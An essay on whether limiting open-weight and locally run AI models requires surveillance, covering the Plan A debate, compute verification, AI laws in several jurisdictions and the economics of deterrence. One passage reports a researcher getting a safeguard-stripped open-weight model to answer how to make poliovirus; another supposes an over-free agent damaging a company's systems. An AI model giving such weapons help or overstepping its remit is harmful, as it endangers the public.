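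There is a strong case that keeping a model from being released does not require surveillance of private computers. The enforcer deals with a known developer, and if the ban succeeds, no copies reach people's laptops. The ban could still fail if someone steals the weights or if a developer in a non-participating country releases a similar model, but searching homes would not fix either problem.

Once people have copied a model, whether a government can still limit its use depends on the model's size and on how many remaining users the government can accept. Rules for clouds and companies could still cover most use of Kimi K3, which is already public, because so few people have the hardware to run it. The same rules would cover much less of the use of a 30-billion-parameter model. As developers make models of that size more capable, fewer of the dangerous ones will depend on a cloud company,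 and a government that didn't stop a model at release will have fewer ways to limit it afterward.

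## If no private computer is searched, does surveillance still grow?

Surveillance could grow even if nobody searches a private computer. If governments stop developers from publishing new weights, inspectors don't have to search laptops for them. But people who would have run the new models at home will have to send their questions to a data centre, where a company and perhaps a government can read them.

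In July 2026, 1a3orn objected to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would register chips and data centres and end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Plan A describes a world where people use AI for almost everything that matters, from running a business to planning an election campaign, so anyone who could read the data centres' traffic would learn about all of it. 1a3orn compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

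### What Plan A promises to keep private

Plan A's main privacy protection is zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to store users' prompts or the model's outputs. Whether it applied would depend on what people used AI for. Models that do AI research would run only in closely monitored research centres. Providers would have to log work in dangerous fields, such as robot building and research relevant to engineered pandemics. Most other uses, including chatbots and AI for doctors or lawyers, could go unrecorded, but only on models less capable than the most advanced ones.

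According to 1a3orn, the plan also caps how much computing power each arrangement may use worldwide. Consumer AI could run on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full zero retention, up to 100 million with "probabilistic" zero retention, and up to 100 billion with no such protection. "Probabilistic" presumably means that providers would keep a random sample of conversations. The plan's outline of its risk levels confirms the limit to older models but leaves the details to a separate document on verification, so the three figures come from 1a3orn's reading.

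If all three caps were full, about one H100-equivalent in a million would offer full privacy, and one in a thousand would offer partial privacy. The smallest cap is about a seventeenth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in December 2025. If 8 billion people shared that cap, each H100-equivalent would have 80,000 users.

The plan is somewhat better than these proportions suggest. Much of the unprotected computing power would probably go to robots and automated industry, and the middle tier alone would provide one H100-equivalent for every 80 people. Still, an AI agent that handles someone's letters and bank account receives as much personal information as a chatbot does, and the caps may not allow enough protected computing power for all such work.

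Even with full zero retention, prompts would still be examined, because Plan A keeps the classifiers that providers use to detect misuse. 1a3orn also finds little in the plan to make a government honour the privacy rules. If the United States or China broke the deal, the other could destroy its computing power, but neither would face a comparable threat for storing people's chats. 1a3orn calls this "a hope, which is not a plan". Scott Alexander, who defends Plan A in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, similarly worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights and skip the measures meant to spread power.

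### What could a server keep secret?

1a3orn says that optical taps on the data centres' cables would give governments physical access to the traffic as readable text. Other designs reveal much less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that compute hashes, which are short, fingerprint-like codes. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but an inspector can later use it to check that the operator has produced the right data, unaltered.

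*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a version in which the operator keeps the readable data and the inspector receives only signed hashes. The inspector can then demand a random sample, which goes into a secure computer that reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose. An article in Lawfare explains the principle behind such checks: cryptography can let one party confirm that another ran the right program on private data, while seeing only the result.

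Inspectors could therefore verify a treaty without reading anyone's chats. But these systems mainly determine what an operator must reveal to an inspector, and the user is not a party to that agreement. The operator also has to keep the readable data for as long as an inspector might ask for a sample, so it can't promise to delete the data immediately. Until the data is deleted, a court or security service could demand it under domestic law.

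Governments could also widen the checks later. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes its system as a platform for many kinds of verification. The system could distinguish training from inference, and it could also check that a data centre runs only approved models and does not use them for forbidden purposes. An inspector has to learn more about the user to check what a computation is for than to check whether a chip is training a model.

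Confidential computing offers stronger protection because it aims to stop even the provider from reading the data while the model processes it. The chip processes the data in a protected area, and the machine can send the user a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that users still have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how they handle the encryption keys. Protection against sophisticated physical attacks is usually limited, so the machines also need enclosures that block or at least record tampering.

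Confidential servers are not yet practical for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. For now, they are best suited to smaller models, some of which people could also run on their own hardware.

Proving which software a server is running is useful only if that software protects privacy. A server could prove that it was running a program that forwards suspicious prompts to the police. It is also hard to prove that data has been deleted. In an early test by the hardware company Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack of servers took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 TB of storage unwiped.

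| Where the model runs | Who could read a conversation | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own computer, offline | Anyone who gets into that computer | The computer's own security |
| An ordinary hosted service | The provider, and officials who obtain its records | The provider's rules and the law |
| A service with zero retention | The provider, while the model is answering | That the provider really stores nothing |
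| A confidential server | Only the approved software, if the protection works | The code, the chip's makers, the keys and the building's security |

### Hosted chats are already open to inspection

Most people who use AI already send their questions to a company's servers. In February 2026, a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned his ChatGPT account months earlier over posts describing gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reportedly discussed whether to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. Alexander uses the case to argue that people who call Plan A dystopian already live with the monitoring they fear. He says the only way to end that monitoring is to adopt Plan A, because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI.

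The first point is right, but the second goes too far. Someone who runs a model at home already avoids this monitoring, and a provider can offer zero data retention without a treaty. Under Plan A, software would also keep screening prompts for misuse.

A participant in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay argued that the US government could in theory already read chats with closed models, and with open models on rented servers, so the only new loss would be local models, which the participant believed very few people use. Another replied that officials today generally have to demand stored conversations from a company and give a reason, even if they lie about it, whereas taps in the data centre could give them direct access.

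The difference matters more now that AI can read the collected data. In the past, a government that collected a billion chats could not have found enough people to read them. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) warns that language models can identify who wrote anonymous text on a large scale, and that governments sometimes get around limits on surveillance by buying commercially available data. The situation isn't hopeless, according to the essay, because AI can also help monitor officials.

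Supporters of Plan A also expect competition to protect users. Plan A makes companies share their research, so their models would be about equally good and the companies might compete on privacy instead. European governments that wanted to use AI for state secrets might insist on audits to check that other governments could not read those secrets. Plan A forecasts that about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035.

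1a3orn doubts that Europe would offer its most secure systems to foreigners, or that the European Union, China or the United States values privacy enough to compete on it. Alexander is also less optimistic than the authors. He notes that the American government can order foreign companies to block users in the United States, and says that they always comply. He expects only technically skilled people to get around the block with a VPN, which hides a user's location, and says these are the same people who can use open-weight models now. One difference is that a dissident whose government cuts off foreign services can still use a model that is already on her disk.

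### Does a private option protect people who don't use it?

In response to the claim that few people run local models, 1a3orn compares local AI to strong encryption. If a reasonable share of the population uses encryption, the government cannot treat its use as a sign of guilt. Everyone else can also switch to it if they start to fear surveillance. Local AI might protect non-users in the same two ways.

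The first benefit depends on having many other users. Popular messaging apps encrypt conversations by default, so a person who uses encryption hardly stands out. Running a model at home takes a deliberate decision, so far fewer people are likely to do it. Offline users depend less on numbers, however, because their computers look like any other gaming PC from the outside. Downloading a model is more likely to leave a record, but users download gpt-oss-120b over 3 million times a month, so police could not sensibly treat every download as suspicious.

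The option to switch to a local model is less valuable than the option to switch to encryption, which costs almost nothing and leaves the message unchanged. A capable local model needs an expensive graphics card and still performs worse than the best hosted models. Someone who suddenly needs privacy may not have the card, or may no longer be able to get the model file. A weaker model could still be good enough to translate a letter or draft a leaflet.

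Open weights also help people who never run a model themselves, so counting only those who run AI at home understates what a ban would take away. This part of 1a3orn's case doesn't depend on the comparison. A medium-sized company can put an open model on servers it controls. Small providers such as Tinfoil, which try to offer as much privacy as possible, can host open models without paying to train their own.

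Encryption and AI also carry different risks, since encryption can hide a plan for a biological attack while a model might help someone write it. A government could accept everything 1a3orn says about privacy and still decide that a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

### A substitute for searching computers, and a separate choice

Reading chats in a data centre can take the place of endpoint surveillance, even though nothing on the user's device inspects or reports anything. A government that wanted to know who was asking AI about explosives would have to monitor millions of PCs if capable models ran mostly at home, but it could get the same information from a few companies if the models ran on servers. Monitoring servers would not show it the photographs and letters on people's disks unless they uploaded them, but it could watch far more people at much lower cost.

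Limiting chips does not by itself require this loss of privacy, which comes from banning open weights and keeping records of AI use. One of Plan A's authors told 1a3orn that the plan would still work without the open-weights ban and with far more inference under zero retention. The author said that publishing weights would probably let terrorists engineer a pandemic eventually, but thought that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. A government could therefore slow AI development and still leave people a private option, if it accepted a higher risk of misuse.

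Governments may not choose the more private version. Another participant argued that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, the people carrying it out would prefer a similar plan that gives them more power, such as Plan A without zero retention. The author answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. The author had earlier told 1a3orn that surveillance would probably be worse under the other plans the AI Futures Project considered, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. The only exception was Plan S, which would shut down large-scale AI research.

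How much the ban would reduce privacy also depends on what developers would have published without it. Alexander suggests that open-weight models might disappear anyway, since a company that had spent $10 billion training a model in 2030 might not want to give it away. This argument applies mainly to the most advanced models. As training gets cheaper, many more organisations could afford to train a model as good as today's open ones and publish it, unless the law stopped them.

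Models downloaded before the ban would work as well as ever, but hosted models would keep improving, so each year people who wanted privacy would have to accept a model further behind the hosted ones.

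## Do AI laws bind developers or the people who run the models?

A ban on new open-weight models, like the one in Plan A, would go well beyond existing law. Current AI laws mostly bind companies that develop models or offer them to the public, and place almost no restrictions on a person who runs downloaded weights at home. The main exceptions concern sexual images. Britain's Parliament has voted to make possessing certain AI models a crime, although the offence was not yet in force in August 2026.

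### The European Union

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the AI Act. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use a system. Providers have duties even if they give the model away. The definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a "personal non-professional activity", so someone who runs an open-weight model at home to translate letters has no duties under the Act.

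A business that uses an AI model may have legal duties, depending on what it uses the model for. For example, a bank must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it to judge their creditworthiness, according to the introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. An inspector can check that the bank did this from the bank's own documents.

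The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include nearly all large language models. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The duties on copyright and training data still apply.

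A provider loses this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about twice as many as OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. The provider must then test the model, keep it secure, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to withdraw or recall a model, but the EU AI Act doesn't require private users to delete downloaded copies.

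Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. Guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For gpt-oss-120b, that would be about 700,000 hours, or 80 years, on a single H100 chip. Removing a model's safeguards at home takes far less computing power, and a person who keeps the result to themselves hasn't put anything on the market.

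### California, New York and Illinois

The Trump administration has tried to remove rules it considers a burden on AI companies, but states have continued to pass them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The three laws cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

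The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", those who train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must also publish a safety plan and send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

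New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that the state laws apply their revenue test only to "large" developers. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from 2026, would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. Having no revenue therefore doesn't by itself exempt an individual from the state laws, but the computing threshold does, because a single H100 running at half its top speed would need about 6,300 years to make 10²⁶ calculations.

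Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it does not take on the original developer's duties. California counts the computing power used for fine-tuning towards the total, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations. A person who only runs the model does no training, so they are not a frontier developer either.

The thresholds also leave out many developers of open-weight models. Training gpt-oss-120b took about a twentieth of the computation in California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given ability is falling sixfold a year. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years, slightly less than it took to train Covenant-72B over the internet.

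A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the law that Illinois enacted, includes a finding about future models from smaller companies. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in the state's law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California applies its law to affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad. But a lower threshold would only bring in smaller developers. A legislature would have to write a different kind of law to bind people who merely run models.

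### China

China's main rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude businesses, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The exclusion doesn't mention individuals, but a person who runs a model alone at home isn't offering a service to anyone.

In China, a developer must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the state's content controls before offering it to the public, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). This applies to foreign companies as well as Chinese ones. If a provider finds that a customer is using its service to break the law, it must act against the customer, keep records and report to the authorities. These rules require a good deal of surveillance,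 which providers carry out on their own servers.

Even China has not extended these rules to private computers, but it may have less reason to. The state already watches the platforms that dissidents would need, and Webster adds that Chinese developers build some political restrictions into the weights. A government without those controls might see local models as a bigger threat.

### Bills before the US Congress

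Three bills would give the US government much more power over the most advanced models. None has become law. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
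| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside AI companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft |

All three are aimed at developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make very large developers hire outside organisations to assess their safety measures. Penalties under that version could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Congressman Scott Franklin, a supporter, said the bill covered only a "handful of companies", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have to report some incidents that had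 harmed nobody, such as losing control of a model. Developers could learn about such incidents from their own systems. An earlier federal draft also did not directly cover most businesses that only use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

The bills could still affect what people can run at home. Under the MONITOR Act, the government could keep a model's weights from the public by refusing to approve its release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If its final text covered models that other people run, some developers might stop publishing weights to avoid lawsuits.

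The SAFE AI Act would also give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Hashim and colleagues expect this power to take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. An order to stop a model would not bind people who had already copied its weights, unless Congress also gave the government power over them.

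The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Laws against sexual deepfakes

Some laws apply to people who run the models, usually because of what they make or share. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025 according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The offence is publication, so the evidence is usually online. British law also forbids creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it. Creating one offline is much harder to discover.

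In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that produce such images or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell or give away a system intended for this purpose. They also may not offer a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material unless they have taken reasonable precautions. If users get around the precautions, the provider must take reasonable corrective steps. What counts as reasonable depends partly on whether the release was open-source.

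The ban also covers deployers who use a system to make these images, but not those who produce one by accident. Because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, a private individual who makes them deliberately at home seems to fall outside the ban, though national criminal law may still apply.

### Britain's ban on possessing certain models

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* comes closest to a ban on local AI. It creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program or information in electronic form, so it can be a file of weights on a private disk. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The official copy of the Act from August 2026 still marked the offence as not in force.

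The offence is narrowly worded. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or pictures of a particular child. The offence is aimed at these people, not at AI developers, so an ordinary image model that somebody could misuse is not meant to count. People have a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the file was. Another defence covers people who received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Websites that unknowingly store such a model avoid liability if they remove it promptly once they find out.

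The offence does not require computers to scan their owners' files. Police can look for the people who sell these models or the sites that link to them. The factsheet mentions an anonymous web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. Someone who trained a model alone and never shared it would be harder to find, although police might discover the model while investigating another crime.

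The same Act does allow one kind of device inspection. If border officers reasonably suspect that a traveller's phone or laptop contains child sexual abuse material, they can require the traveller to unlock it. Software then compares the files with a police database of known images in about 15 seconds, and the officer sees only whether there is a match. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence and leads to seizure of the device and a full forensic copy.

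In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% yielded useful intelligence. The sample is too small to show how often such checks would succeed, and it doesn't show what scanning everyone would find. The software searches for known images, not AI models, and a similar check for weights would miss fine-tuned or compressed copies.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats "nudification tools", which make clothed people appear naked, more leniently. It bans making, adapting and supplying them, according to the government's overview, which does not list possession.

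### Senator Hawley's import ban

Senator Josh Hawley's S.321, which would ban imports of Chinese AI, would do more than any other US bill to expose ordinary downloaders to legal penalties. It would also ban exports of AI technology to China, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Hawley took the penalties from US export control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison. He introduced the bill on 29 January 2025, and it had not advanced as of January 2026.

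An import ban would not require anyone to monitor private computers, since a website or internet provider may have a record of the download. But many Chinese models are also available from American websites, and Americans have modified and renamed them. Someone who downloaded one from a server in Virginia could argue that they had not imported anything. To cover those downloads, Congress would have to ban possession of the models.

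### No law yet tries to remove every copy

These laws are good evidence that governments can require tests, incident reports and safety plans without looking inside private computers. They are weak evidence about a ban on local copies of a dangerous model, because none imposes one. Even the EU's power to order a recall binds only the provider, not the people who have the file at home.

The British offence is the closest test case, but it differs from such a ban because it can do some good even if many offenders escape. Each model that police seize can no longer produce abuse images for its owner. Partial enforcement would not be enough if any single copy of a model could help someone kill thousands of people. The threat of prison might persuade some owners to delete their copies, but lawmakers would still need a way to find the rest.

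The other difference is that a general-purpose model has many legitimate uses, while a model adapted to create abuse images has almost none outside police work and safety testing. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems. If a law banned possession of that model, Hugging Face and everyone else who had lawfully downloaded it would be breaking the law unless they deleted it or obtained an exemption. Such a law might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

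## Can penalties after the fact replace monitoring?

Governments enforce most criminal laws without watching everyone. Police investigate when evidence points to a suspect, a judge may let them search that person's computer, and a court punishes the offender. Enforcing limits on local AI this way would leave nearly all private computers alone. Some people would still break the law, and this approach relies on the threat of punishment to keep their number down.

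Existing law covers much of the harm that people could do with a local model. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that hacking, defamation and malpractice are illegal or open to lawsuits whether or not the offender uses AI. A June 2026 executive order tells the US attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Police can start investigating such attacks from the victim's damaged systems. When someone merely keeps a forbidden model, there is no victim to report it, so police would seldom have grounds for a search.

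### How large does a penalty have to be?

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats a crime as a gamble. The offender gains Y and, with probability p, suffers a penalty f. The value that the offender can expect from the crime is:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U stands for how much the person values an outcome. People commit the offence if EU is higher than what they could get by using their time and money in another way. For someone who cares only about the average result, and who would otherwise gain nothing, the law deters the offence when:

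p × f > Y

Suppose someone could gain $1,000 by using a banned model, and the fine is $50,000. The ban deters that person if the chance of punishment is above 2%, because 2% of $50,000 is $1,000.

By the same formula, a fine of $5 million would need only a 0.02% chance of conviction. Large fines with rare convictions look attractive to a government that doesn't want to monitor computers. They also save money, since raising the chance of conviction takes more police officers, judges and juries. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely.

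He also saw problems with relying on harsh penalties. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. And U.S. data on serious crimes suggested that offenders responded more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment.

### Why harsher sentences add little

Later research supports the second point. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One possible reason is that someone who is arrested can lose friends and social standing even if the sentence is light. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) adds that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

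A longer sentence for fraud because the offender used a banned model would be the same kind of measure as Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia. Prosecutors there took gun crimes to federal court, where people with a criminal record faced much longer prison sentences than under state law. Raphael and Ludwig, whose study Nagin reviews, compared Richmond with similar cities and found no apparent deterrent effect.

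California's "three strikes" law had some effect. It threatened people who had two convictions for serious crimes with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, in an experiment with people who had not paid court fines, even a short time in jail was a powerful threat when it was imminent and very likely.

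People act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, calls the perceived certainty of punishment the most important factor, but says research suggests that deterrence is a costly way to achieve small gains in compliance. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that governments may get more from investing in monitoring and detection than from raising penalties for AI offences.

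Penalties work best when people expect to be caught, so relying on them instead of monitoring could weaken deterrence. But investigators can detect a crime without monitoring the offender's computer. Stolen money, published images and damaged systems can all lead them to a suspect.

### What did the lawsuits against file-sharers achieve?

In the early 2000s, millions of Americans copied songs from one another's computers through peer-to-peer networks, and the record industry tried to stop them by suing individuals. In April 2003, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) won a ruling that required the internet provider Verizon to identify two customers. According to survey data reported by CNN Money (2003), the number of homes acquiring music files fell 28%, from 14.5 million in April to 10.4 million in June.

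The threat mostly affected people who had downloaded little. Those who kept downloading averaged 63 files in June, up from 59 in April, according to Internet News' *RIAA's Subpoena Strategy is Chilling Downloads*.

The recording industry sued its first 261 people on 8 September 2003. By the following January, the share of online Americans who downloaded music had halved, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004). A fifth of those who still downloaded or shared files said they did so less often because of the suits. Some people may have become less willing to admit to downloading in a survey. TechNewsWorld noted that the findings showed a decrease only in the United States. An analyst it quoted said file-sharing remained strong elsewhere, including in places the RIAA couldn't reach.

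The effect didn't last. By 2008, the industry had sued, threatened or settled with at least 30,000 people, according to the digital rights group EFF (2008). Settlements often exceeded $5,000, and a jury awarded $222,000 against one person over 24 songs, although the judge later ordered a new trial. The law allowed up to $150,000 per song. Yet the Benton Institute's *File Sharing Lawsuits at a Crossroads, After 5 Years of RIAA Litigation* reported that people were still copying billions of songs a year. EFF's Fred von Lohmann, who opposed the suits, said in IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) that nobody disputed that file-sharing had grown throughout the campaign.

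*Lesson Spurned?* also found that the networks had gained users steadily since the sharp fall in 2003. It concluded that the campaign had reduced music downloads but hardly affected participation in the networks. Users knew that the industry was suing only over music, so they kept exchanging other kinds of files.

Becker's formula helps explain why the threat wore off. If 10.4 million homes were sharing music and the industry acted against 30,000 people in five years, each home had about a 0.3% chance of being targeted. At $5,000 a settlement, the expected cost was about $14 over the five years, roughly the price of one CD. The early drop suggests people at first thought the risk was much higher.

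Offline use of AI would be harder to punish than file-sharing. People on a peer-to-peer network connect to strangers, so investigators can join the network and see who is offering files. They could find people who share banned weights the same way, but someone who runs a model offline doesn't connect to anyone. Von Lohmann suspected that the lawsuits had pushed some people into sharing among friends. People could share weights that way too, by passing round a memory stick.

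### Who has something to lose?

Civil liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, has the same weakness if nobody can identify the offender. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) compares liability with rules that apply before any harm occurs. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether offenders can pay, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run.

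Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the argument in mathematical form. A person spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of causing harm h. Society wants to minimise x + p(x) × h. The person instead minimises:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victim sues, and y is everything the liable person owns. Liability leaves people too careless when they are poor, because they can't pay more than they own, or when they are hard to identify, because they are less likely to be sued. If q or y is low enough, regulation works better than liability. The table applies the last part of the formula to three made-up cases.

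| Who causes the harm | Harm (h) | Assets (y) | Chance of a suit (q) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless hobbyist | $2 million | $50,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| Company | $2 million | $500 million | 90% | $1.8 million |
| Mass-casualty attacker | $10 billion | $50,000 | 100% | $50,000 |

If the hobbyist gave an AI agent too much freedom and it damaged another company's systems, the hobbyist would, on these figures, expect to pay only 0.5% of the cost. A prison sentence would add to the threat, but it can't deter someone who doesn't realise the agent is dangerous. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, notes that the state can simply inform people if it knows more about a danger than they do. A clear public warning might therefore prevent more accidents of this kind than a harsher penalty.

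Liability works best against the company, because it has assets and victims can usually find it. But even large firms can cause more harm than they can pay for. When this weakens their incentive to be careful but doesn't remove it, it is better in Shavell's model to combine liability with a minimum safety standard.

Neither formula offers much hope of deterring the attacker. Some of the people Bostrom worries about would kill on a huge scale even if they suffered greatly for it, so no penalty would outweigh what they expect to gain. Punishment would also come too late for the victims. Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable when nobody can undo the harm. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its safeguards, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't say whether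 the instructions would have worked.

Prevention doesn't have to involve the attacker's computer. Shavell gives the example of a reservoir, where a fence may be cheaper and more effective than a fine if police would struggle to catch polluters. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as instructions. Curl and Rozenshtein describe rules that would require online marketplaces to check who buys chemicals and laboratory equipment, and to report suspicious purchases. These rules would create records about buyers without requiring anyone to search their computers. They wouldn't stop a cyberattack, which may need only software.

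Another way to deal with offenders who can't pay is to punish a dangerous act before it causes harm. In Shavell's example, an act brings the offender $50 and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If a court punishes only after harm occurs, it can deter only people who own at least $500, because they face the penalty just one time in ten. If the state punishes the act every time, it can deter anyone with at least $50.

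But this assumes the state notices every act. If it noticed only one in ten, the offender would again need $500. When the dangerous act is running a model offline, the state can hardly notice it without access to the computer, so punishing the act itself would still require monitoring.

### Banning business use and punishing private harm

A proposal from June 2026 would ban businesses from using AI models that the government has not approved, and severely punish private individuals who use such models to cause harm. The police would have no reason to check what people run at home unless they suspected someone of causing harm.

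The ban on business use could work reasonably well. If a company would gain $1 million from an unapproved model and faced a $20 million fine, a 5% chance of having to pay it would cancel out the gain. In a large company, many employees would know which model it used, and any of them could report it. A two-person firm would be harder to catch and might not be able to pay the fine.

Penalties for private users would add less, since many harmful uses are already crimes and the evidence that severe sentences deter crime is weak. These penalties would work best when the victim can identify the offender, as when someone makes a sexual deepfake of a former partner. Shavell argues that the law should use what victims already know, which is cheaper than having the state search for offenders.

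An anonymous fraudster is much harder to punish. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that malicious users can send their traffic through foreign servers, which makes them expensive or impossible to trace. MacCarthy regards offenders outside US jurisdiction as the main enforcement problem and sees cooperation with China as the solution. The US and China already work together against online child abuse networks and scam centres. More investigators and better cooperation would probably deter offenders more than longer sentences would, because they raise the chance that offenders are caught.

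The law would also have to define "harmful use" narrowly. Curl and Rozenshtein fear that vague penalties could discourage journalists from testing models for bias and small businesses from using helpful tools. Punishing mere possession would change the enforcement problem, because the illegal file may never have left its owner's disk. Britain's new possession offence, for example, covers such files.

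### The thousand people who don't comply

Suppose a million people have a model when a law bans it, and 99.9% of them delete it. That would be far better compliance than the record industry ever achieved, but a thousand people would still have the model.

Becker asks how many offences a society should permit, because preventing them also takes resources. For fraud, the answer is more than zero. If each of the thousand people stole $10,000 a year with the model's help, their victims would lose $10 million. That would be a serious crime problem, but police and courts could handle it without inspecting a million computers. A thousand holdouts would also be acceptable under a ban meant to reduce copyright infringement or dependence on foreign suppliers.

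Penalties for sexual deepfakes are worthwhile for the same reason as Britain's possession offence: even partial enforcement means fewer victims.

Cyberattacks are a harder case because one person could shut down a hospital or a power company. A thousand holdouts would be easier to tolerate once companies had fixed the flaws the model finds.

If the model would let one person kill thousands, a thousand copies are too many, especially since people planning an attack would be among the last to delete theirs. Longer prison sentences would do little to change that. The government would have to protect the possible targets, control the materials an attacker needs, or find some way to stop the remaining copies from running.

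## Can a device block a use without watching or reporting its owner?

If computers blocked a banned model, no one would have to find the owners of the remaining copies to stop them from running it. A device can block a use without reporting it. Photocopiers, for example, have blocked the copying of banknotes for more than twenty years. Blocking a use without watching the owner is harder, because a device usually has to check what its owner is doing before allowing it. How closely it has to check depends on what the rule forbids.

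### Restriction, monitoring and reporting

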